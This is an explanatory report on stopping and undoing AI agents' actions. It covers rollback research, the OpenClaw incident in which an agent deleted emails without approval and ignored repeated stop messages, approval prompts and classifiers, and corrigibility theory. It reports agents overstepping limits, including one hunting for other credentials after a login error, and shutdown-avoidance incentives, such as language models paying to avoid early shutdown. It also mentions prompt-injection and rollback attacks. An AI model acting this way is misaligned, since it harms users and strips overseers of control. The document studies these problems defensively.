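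Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems with unexpected changes. In one, several people travel to a Thanksgiving dinner for which the turkey must be in the oven by 2 pm. In another, traffic disrupts someone's errands before a wedding. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM kept to the constraints and adapted to disruptions better than language models alone. The tests measure whether a plan is still consistent after a change, and revising a plan is easier than reversing a real action, such as getting money back from a customer.

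Users can also change their minds while an agent is working, which calls for similar software. Zhai and colleagues, who sort actions by how reversible they are, built a program called the Revision Absorber. It looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and goes back to the point just before it. Where it can, it reverses or compensates for the actions after that point, and the model then replans the rest of the task.

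The researchers prove that returning to this point takes the least work, provided that going further back never takes less. Returning to a later point would keep the conflicting action, and returning to an earlier one would discard more of what the agent had finished.

They tested it on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, in which the user revised the request partway. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The main experiment comprised 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, and these are the average results for five ways of handling the revision:

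| Response to the revision | Quality (1–5) | Finished steps discarded | Text processed (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the revised request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Compensate everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Continue with the new request, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

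The small difference in quality between the Revision Absorber and a full restart could be due to chance. The Absorber discarded far fewer finished steps and needed fewer compensating actions, which matters when each one costs money or bothers somebody. However, it processed more tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) than a restart, so it did not save computation. Its advantage over simply continuing shrank from 0.33 points with DeepSeek-V3 to 0.03 with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model.

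The test probably overstates how well the method works. Each revision contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken, and the Absorber discarded less than one step on average, so the conflict usually lay at the end of the work so far. If the shop instead decided after 17 refunds that customer 5 should not get one, the Absorber would go back to the point before the fifth refund and compensate everything after it. It would ask 13 customers to return their money, then refund the 12 who were entitled to it a second time. The proof only compares points within a single sequence that the agent could return to. It does not consider undoing one action and leaving later ones in place, which would take far fewer actions here.

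Zhai and colleagues also varied the reversibility ratio ρ, their measure of how reversible a task's tools are, from 1.0 down to 0.25. They argue that a run of *n* steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with an unavoidable cost. The formula can be far off because the ratio counts the tools available, not how often the agent calls each one. With a ratio of 0.5, it predicts at least 50 such actions in 100 steps, but an agent that spends 90 of those steps reading files can take at most ten.

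### Looking for an undo before acting

Before running an action, a harness can also check whether it can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a manually written list of what each tool changes and which other tool could reverse it. When the model requests a change, POLAR searches the list for a sequence of calls that would undo it.

Each step in that sequence gets a score. An exact inverse can score up to 1, compensation scores less, depending on what it would lose, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The lowest step score becomes the score for the whole sequence. POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. POLAR does not run the undo sequence in advance, so a passing score means only that the call can be undone in theory.

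The researchers tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. For each of six models at each business, they attempted 150 runs with POLAR and 150 without it. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. On shop tasks, five of the six models did worse with POLAR, and the score of gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

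The blocked calls suggest that this happens because POLAR stops actions that are hard to undo even when they are the point of the task. In the shop, it most often stopped returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers are usually entitled to. It would probably block the first of the 40 refunds as well, so no customer would get any money.

A further test casts doubt on the airline gains. Kang and colleagues ran a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. Their airline list contained no exact inverses, so this version blocked nearly every change. One of the weaker models gained 0.087 with it, compared with 0.080 with the full version in the same series of tests. The search for an undo may therefore have added nothing beyond the benefit of making a weak agent do less. The researchers also acknowledge that the task scores do not measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

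The same experiment included a simplified saga method, based on SagaLLM, that used a register of compensating actions. It beat the unprotected agent in 7 of the 18 combinations, going by the published averages. Like POLAR, it mainly helped the weaker models on airline tasks. The researchers caution that it adapts the original system and does not reproduce it.

Waghmare and Sufi propose asking a person for approval instead of blocking the call. Their classifier puts each call into one of five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and by default requests approval unless the call changes nothing or is fully restorable. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including some in which attackers had planted instructions in the material the agent read.

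The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to specific actions. The classifier would have asked for approval before all 29, while a simple rule that asks before every change would have done so for 18. Catching the other 11 depended on treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers treated such visits as ordinary reading, the classifier also caught 18.

It did not save people much effort. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. A rule that asks only before severe actions would have asked 1,087 times but caught only 9 of the 29 attacks. The test does not show how often people would have approved the harmful actions when asked.

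### Labels that fail in context

All these methods depend on somebody knowing what an action does and how to reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi published draft labels for how reversible the actions of 536 tools that connect agents to other software are. Waghmare first proposed the labels, definitions and classifier alone, using AI assistance to draft the labels. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 placed the tool in a less reversible class. Part of the disagreement is about which effects to count, because an action may make an easily reversed change to a file but also send somebody a notification.

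Several of the register's labels were correct only in some circumstances. The register classes a commit in git, the version-control program, as restorable because another git command can undo it. This usually worked in the experiments. But if the agent had committed while merging two versions of the code, the undo command lost git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had since added a commit, the command undid the colleague's commit instead of the agent's.

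A similar problem arose in a database after an agent created a table and somebody added a row to it. Deleting the table, the apparent opposite of creating it, also erased the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a program that checked only for the original state would have reported success.

When the researchers reopened a closed browser tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a simple text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in an editor with formatting. A label based only on the tool's name cannot capture these differences, and the model requesting the call may not have information about which browser or type of editor it is using.

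Waghmare and Sufi say an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, whoever is restoring it has the authority to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The refund run meets the first condition only for the shop's own records. It fails the second because the money is in the customers' accounts, and the third because the customers have received it and most have read about it. A better harness could reduce mistaken refunds, but once the payment company has paid, getting the money back depends on other people.

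### Restored agents that repeat an action

An agent can repeat an action even if every restoration works as designed. After a restoration, the model generates its next tool call again and may word it differently, for example by requesting one €50 refund for two orders instead of two €25 refunds. If the harness derives the idempotency key, which the payment company uses to detect duplicates, from the wording of the request, the company receives a new key and pays again. The harness should therefore check each new request against its log of completed actions and stop if the customer has already received the money.

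According to Waghmare and Sufi, a system called ACRFence records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what an agent can retry after a checkpoint is restored. Its creators, Zheng and colleagues, call the problem a "semantic rollback attack", since someone who can trigger a restoration might use it to obtain a second payment. The log of effects needs as much protection as the payment credentials, because an agent or attacker who could change it could make a completed refund look as if it never happened.

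*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next, including records of the outside effects they have caused. It describes the collection as a map of the field rather than a complete count. These works focus more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors, and the survey calls rollback "the rarest capability".

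## The OpenClaw inbox deletion and how people interrupt agents

Halting an agent early leaves less to undo, provided the halt works. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment research at Meta, repeatedly told her agent to stop while it was deleting emails from her inbox. It kept going until she shut it down at the computer.

The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and other services. Yue ran hers on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and messaged it from her phone. She told the story on X with screenshots, and Willison (2026) describes it on his blog.

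Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began removing emails without asking. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. One of its commands included a note about trashing every email older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:01 Yue wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended every process on it.

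Accounts of the damage vary. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. In a later exchange, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Yue could probably have recovered most of them, because the commands in the screenshots went to Gmail, which normally keeps trashed emails for 30 days, and archiving an email only moves it out of the inbox.

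### Why the agent started and why it did not stop

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run fills the window, the harness replaces older text with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost.

Yue's explanation that compaction removed her instruction is plausible but unproven. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something and had not worked that part out. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it, which seems to contradict her explanation. But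 her question repeated the instruction, so the model could have given the same reply whether or not compaction had removed the original.

VelvetShark's guide to OpenClaw's memory points out that Yue's instruction existed only in the conversation, not in a file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that OpenClaw has a memory file whose contents survive compaction, and the agent added the rule to that file after the incident. A rule in the file is harder to lose, but it is still text that the model may fail to follow, like the safety rules at PocketOS. Read-only access would have been safer, because the agent only needed to read the emails to make its suggestions and Gmail would have blocked every deletion.

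Compaction also does not explain why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop, because her messages were the newest text in the conversation. The harness may have held them until the current run ended, or the model may have received them and produced more deletions anyway. The screenshots show when Yue sent the messages but not when the model received them, which the harness's log could show.

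Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw already had a stop command, the word "stop", which the software handles without involving the model. None of her messages was that word alone. According to its release notes, OpenClaw version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her posts drew attention, adds "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger a stop, and accepts exclamation marks after them. The phrase must still be the whole message. Two of Yue's three messages would now work, but the one at 6:02, "Stop don't do anything", does not match any phrase the notes list. A user in a hurry should not have to guess the wording, and a stop button on the phone would avoid the problem.

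### Four places where a stop can act

Yue's messages and what she did after running to the computer acted on different parts of the system. A stop can act on the model, the harness, the operating system that runs the harness, or the agent's access to outside services.

| Where the stop acts | What it depends on | What may still be running |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through a message | The harness delivers the message in time, and the model makes no further tool calls | The current command, and any other agents that the first one has started |
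| The harness, which refuses further tool calls | The harness recognises the signal, even while a command is running | Commands running in the background, and requests already sent to other services |
| The operating system, which ends the agent's processes | Somebody can get to the computer and end the right processes | Programs the agent started separately, and work on other companies' computers |
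| Outside services, through revocation | The service enforces the change at once, and the agent has no other credentials | The agent itself, and its work with every other service |

A message is the weakest of these because it works only if the model follows it. It may also come too late, since a single tool call can do a lot of work. One of the notes in Yue's screenshots reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If a command contains a loop that trashes a thousand emails, the harness may not call the model again until the loop has finished. Even a model that always follows requests to stop can't act on one before then, unless the harness interrupts the command.

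A stop built into the harness does not depend on the model, and the harness can trigger it without anyone watching. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check tool calls and block dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness stops the agent and asks the user for input after three blocked calls in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is available, the harness ends the process.

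Ending the processes worked for Yue, but she had to be near the machine. Users of agents that run on a company's servers usually cannot do this and depend on the company's stop function. Ending the processes abruptly also prevents the harness from recording the reply to its last call, so that call remains in doubt, like the 18th refund. The agent may also start again if the computer is set to restart it automatically.

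Yue might have been able to revoke the agent's access to Gmail from her phone, through her Google account settings. Revoking access works even if the agent's computer is out of reach, but the agent receives only an error message and may look for another way to finish the task. Anthropic describes an incident in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials without asking. The PocketOS agent had also found its token after a login problem. Revoking access is therefore safest when the user also halts the agent or revokes every credential it can find.

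### What developers tell models about being stopped

Developers try to make the first kind of stop more reliable through training. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them not to undermine the ability of the people responsible for them to correct or shut them down. A model may object, but it may not resist through deception or sabotage. Anthropic also asks the models to be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is usually when waiting for human confirmation is most worth the delay.

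OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, contains similar rules. Under the September 2025 edition, models must not treat avoiding shutdown as a goal in itself. They should keep side effects small, make them clear to the user, and prefer actions that are easier to reverse. Agents should also work within an agreed scope, which includes when they have to pause for approval.

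Under these rules, an agent in the same situation as Yue's should have asked before the first deletion and stopped when she first objected. But training a model on a rule only makes it more likely to follow the rule, and no rule can make it respond to a message that the harness does not deliver.

### What happens when people interrupt a model

When asked to stop, a model only has to stop making tool calls. But people often interrupt an agent to change its task, and the model then has to combine the new information with unfinished work.

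Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They interrupted the models during mathematics and programming problems, either by making them answer before they had finished reasoning or by changing the problem while they were working on it.

Models that scored well without interruptions sometimes failed unpredictably when interrupted. When new information came late in the reasoning, performance fell by up to 60%. Wu and colleagues identify three patterns of failure, whose names describe the output and are not claims about feelings. In "reasoning leakage", a model that has to stop early continues its reasoning inside the final answer. In "panic", a model under time pressure stops reasoning altogether and gives a wrong answer. In "self-doubt", performance drops as the model tries to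 incorporate new information.

These tests measure the quality of answers, not whether an agent stops acting, so they are more relevant to redirecting an agent than to halting one. They also predate the current models. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, agents that simply continued with a revised request likewise did worse than agents that knew it from the start. If an agent has not yet changed anything external, restarting it with the full, corrected request may therefore work better than correcting it midway. Once it has, restarting brings back the problem of duplicate actions.

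### How often people step in

The largest body of data on how often people interrupt agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published five days before Yue's story spread. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, they could analyse only individual tool calls, and took a random sample of 998,481. To protect privacy, they used Claude to classify the conversations instead of reading them, and grouped the results.

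Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

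Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That fits the figures, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures do not show how many interruptions prevented damage or came too late.

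Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. The researchers caution that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask at the right moment, so asking often does not prove good judgement.

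In the sample of individual tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls in the sample came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

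The share of irreversible actions is low partly because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and programmers can undo most changes to code. The sample also counts calls rather than tasks, so an agent that edits hundreds of files counts for far more than one that sends a single payment. Claude judged each call without seeing what happened afterwards, and could not always tell a real action from a test. A share of 0.8% still means that one call in 125 is irreversible, and a long task can contain hundreds of calls.

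All the data come from one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic concludes that people do not need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. Yue was watching her agent and noticed the problem, but she could not stop the agent from where she was.

### Approval before each action

An approval prompt would have let Yue intervene earlier, by refusing an action before it took effect. She had asked the model to wait for her consent, so the safeguard depended on that request staying in the model's context and on the model following it. A harness can enforce the same rule by holding each tool call until a person approves it, and compaction cannot remove a rule enforced this way.

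The usual objection is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

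An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

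The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But there are signs of habit in real work too. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents, found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points with continued use, while reviewers' comments fell by 22%, according to the essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). If the code was good, the greater trust could be justified, so these figures alone do not prove that the reviews got worse.

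Anthropic's answer is to let a second model, called a classifier, do most of the approving. In auto mode, actions that only read data and edits to files within the project mostly go ahead without a check. For other actions, such as running commands, the classifier decides whether the call is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to allow something it should block. It blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment.

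The classifier does worse on real mistakes by agents. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A request to clean up a piece of work, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

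Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the flagged sessions may not represent the rest, so part of the difference could come from the people and tasks involved.

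Since August 14, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. The company sells agents that run for hours without supervision, so it benefits if customers are content with fewer approval prompts. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and concedes that someone who carefully checks every action may be worse off with the classifier. It has advised policymakers not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The experiment supports that advice for long runs of routine prompts, but is weaker evidence about a rare prompt before a major payment.

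A common compromise is to require human approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic measured these at 0.8% of actions, so an agent making 250 tool calls would ask for approval about twice instead of 250 times. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The software also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier was built to ask mainly before such actions, but it interrupted people about as often as a rule that asked before every change.

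This compromise would not have protected Yue's inbox either. Moving an email to the trash is reversible, so a harness that required approval only for irreversible actions would have let the agent trash hundreds of emails. A better rule would also account for how many items an action affects and whether the user has told the agent to wait.

The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as its frequency. Claude Code users refused only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task. They may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger, but they evidently weren't approving plans by reflex. Yue's original request also called for a plan first, since the agent was supposed to suggest what to delete and then wait. To make that reliable, the harness could give the agent read-only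 access while it drew up the list, show the list to Yue, and let an ordinary program trash only the emails she had approved.

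## Theories of an agent that accepts being switched off

A stop button works only if the agent doesn't interfere with it. Long before companies sold agents built on language models, researchers doubted that an agent would leave the button alone. They had in mind a program that always picks the action that best serves a fixed goal. Such a program achieves less of its goal if somebody switches it off, so an action that keeps it running scores higher than one that allows the shutdown, even if the program has no survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's line about a robot with an errand, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

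In this literature, an agent is any program that chooses actions, with or without a language model. It prefers one outcome to another only in the sense that it would choose the first. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and a maximiser takes the action with the highest expected number.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the fault. It also keeps itself correctable as it changes and creates other agents.

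The researchers then study a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They set five conditions for its utility function:

- The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause somebody else to.
- Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

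An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down once somebody has pressed the button. The difficulty is the size of the reward. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for normal work, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. For one point of lost work, it can either block the button, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke people into pressing it, which raises the chance to 90%. Its expected scores are then:

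| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. The range narrows as the agent loses less utility by interfering. The right reward also changes during a task, because luck changes what the agent can still expect from its normal work. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility, without exotic assumptions.

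*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes deliberately giving an agent a high reward for being shut down, so that shutdown is its goal. If such an agent escaped human control and reached its own off-button, it would press the button instead of harming people. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that cannot reach the button might do harm on purpose so that people press it. Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

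Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, had suggested adjusting the reward automatically, a method called utility indifference. Let *U*ₙ be the score for normal work and *U*ₛ the score for shutting down properly. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives *U*ₛ plus a correction *f*, which depends on its earlier action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

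When the shutdown button is pressed, the correction gives the agent the utility it would have expected without the press. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any of its normal work to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues prove this and then show two ways in which the method still fails.

The agent may press the button to avoid bad news. In one example, it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press, so it expects 10 points either way and builds the arm.

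The agent also makes no effort to keep what it creates under control. If it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines respond to the shutdown button, because the correction makes up for any points it would lose if they kept running after someone pressed it.

The construction example also raises the question of what counts as a proper shutdown, which no formula settles. When somebody presses the button, the agent could stop the machines at once, which might endanger people nearby, or stay active for hours to take down what it has started. Soares and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined a proper shutdown, and admit that this is unrealistic. They conclude that the shutdown problem is unsolved and that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation.

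### Interruptions that teach the agent nothing

The agents in *Corrigibility* avoid shutdown because they calculate its consequences. An agent that learns by trial and error could come to avoid it without any such calculation, because interruptions reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 points on average, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody intended to teach it that.

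Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choices, separate from the task it is learning. They call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody would interrupt it again. It should not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, both move the estimate towards a new target:

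- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the reward just received plus the value of the best action in the next situation.
- Sarsa uses *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

The factor *γ*, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. When a person overrides the robot outside, Q-learning still bases the trip's value on the best action available to the robot there. Sarsa bases it on the action the person forced, so its estimate is too low. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by ignoring the forced action in the update and using one drawn from the agent's own policy for choosing actions.

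The guarantee holds only in the long run. The proofs for both methods assume a finite number of situations and an agent that tries every action in each of them infinitely often. If a person could always stop the robot at the same door, it would never learn what lies behind the door. The agent therefore has to ignore some interruptions, obeying a growing share as it learns. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the ignored share after *t* steps is *c*/log *t*, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller *c* lowers the share, but the share still reaches zero only in the limit, which is hard to accept for an emergency stop.

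Orseau and Armstrong also leave open the case of an interruption announced in advance, where the agent should both accept the halt and arrange its current work so that the halt does little damage. OpenAI's researchers later proposed something similar, a fallback script for when an agent is halted after sending only some of a set of invitations.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent has the right goal. Their agent is supposed to do what a human values but is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human allow it or press the switch.

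In an invented example, an agent is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. A human who always judges correctly allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring to that human yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent gains by leaving its off switch enabled because the human knows something the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the agent considers both a good and a bad result possible.

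People make mistakes, however. If the human errs with probability *e* in either direction, deferring yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*. The same calculation for more confident agents gives:

| Chance that the action is good | Act without asking | Defer | Deferring is best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | *e* is below about 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | *e* is below about 0.18 |
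| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | *e* is below about 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never |

A more confident agent needs a more reliable human before it gains anything by deferring. People sometimes want an agent not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a wrongly confident agent makes the same calculation and also bypasses its switch.

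Assuming the same error rate for good and bad actions overstates how well real supervisors catch bad ones. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, testers approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and Claude Code users approve about 97% of all prompts. If these are the rough approval rates for bad and good actions, an agent that is 90% sure its action is good expects about 7.0 from deferring, almost the same as from acting alone. At 60%, deferring yields about −1.1, so the agent would do better to switch itself off. Even if people are more careful at work than those testers were, the argument for keeping the switch depends on people using it well, and approving by habit removes much of the agent's reason to ask.

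The original paper uses a milder model of human error, in which people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the agent holds.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that trying to solve the problem by making the agent very uncertain also makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also concede that in their game the human's decision is the agent's only source of information. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

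Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. If programmers build an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them, it may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The agent is uncertain about how to reach its goal, but the goal itself is wrong. The off-switch game avoids this outcome only if the values the agent thinks humans might hold include the correct ones, and if it treats a press of the switch as evidence about which are correct.

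### Agents with no preference between shorter and longer runs

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proposes building agents that have no motive to stay switched on. They would have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run ends when the agent shuts down. Such an agent would pick the better of two ways to spend an hour, but it would choose at random between running for an hour and running for a day because it has no preference between them.

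Lacking a preference between two runs is different from rating them as equal. If an agent rated a short run as equal to both a good long run and a poor long run, it would have to rate the two long runs as equal to be consistent, and then it would not care how well it did its work. An agent that lacks a preference between the short run and either long run can choose between them at random, yet always choose the good long run over the poor one.

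This should matter most when an agent must give something up to stay on. Suppose an agent has an even chance of a short run worth 4 points or a long run worth 10, for an average of 7. If it interferes with its shutdown, it loses a point in either case but raises the chance of the long run to 90%, for an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4. An ordinary maximiser therefore interferes. Thornley's agent compares short runs with short runs (3 against 4) and long runs with long runs (9 against 10). Interfering is worse in both comparisons, so it leaves the shutdown alone. Thornley proves that his condition, together with some others, implies this behaviour, which he calls neutrality. A neutral agent never gives anything up to make one length of run more likely than another.

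To train such agents, developers have the agent repeat the same task many times and reduce its reward whenever it picks a run length it has already picked often. They also measure its score against the best possible score for that length, so a long run brings no more reward than a short one. The agent gets the most reward by varying the length and doing as well as it can within each. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this with simple agents that collect coins in a gridworld, a small maze of squares, and found that the agents learned to do both.

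Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks and language models. In one of their gridworlds, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it walks over a button that delays the shutdown by one step. The extra step lets it reach a coin worth 4 instead of one worth 2. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and takes the best coin within reach either way. To the researchers' surprise, agents trained to behave this way did better in new mazes than conventionally trained agents. Their share of the coins available for the run length they chose was 11% larger with one learning method and 18% larger with another.

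They also trained two language models that are small by current standards, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered good and bad versions of both a short run and a long run. They then tested the models on 500 prompts of an unfamiliar kind, in which the model could give something up to make an early shutdown less likely, much as in the example with 7 and 8.4 points.

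| Result | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

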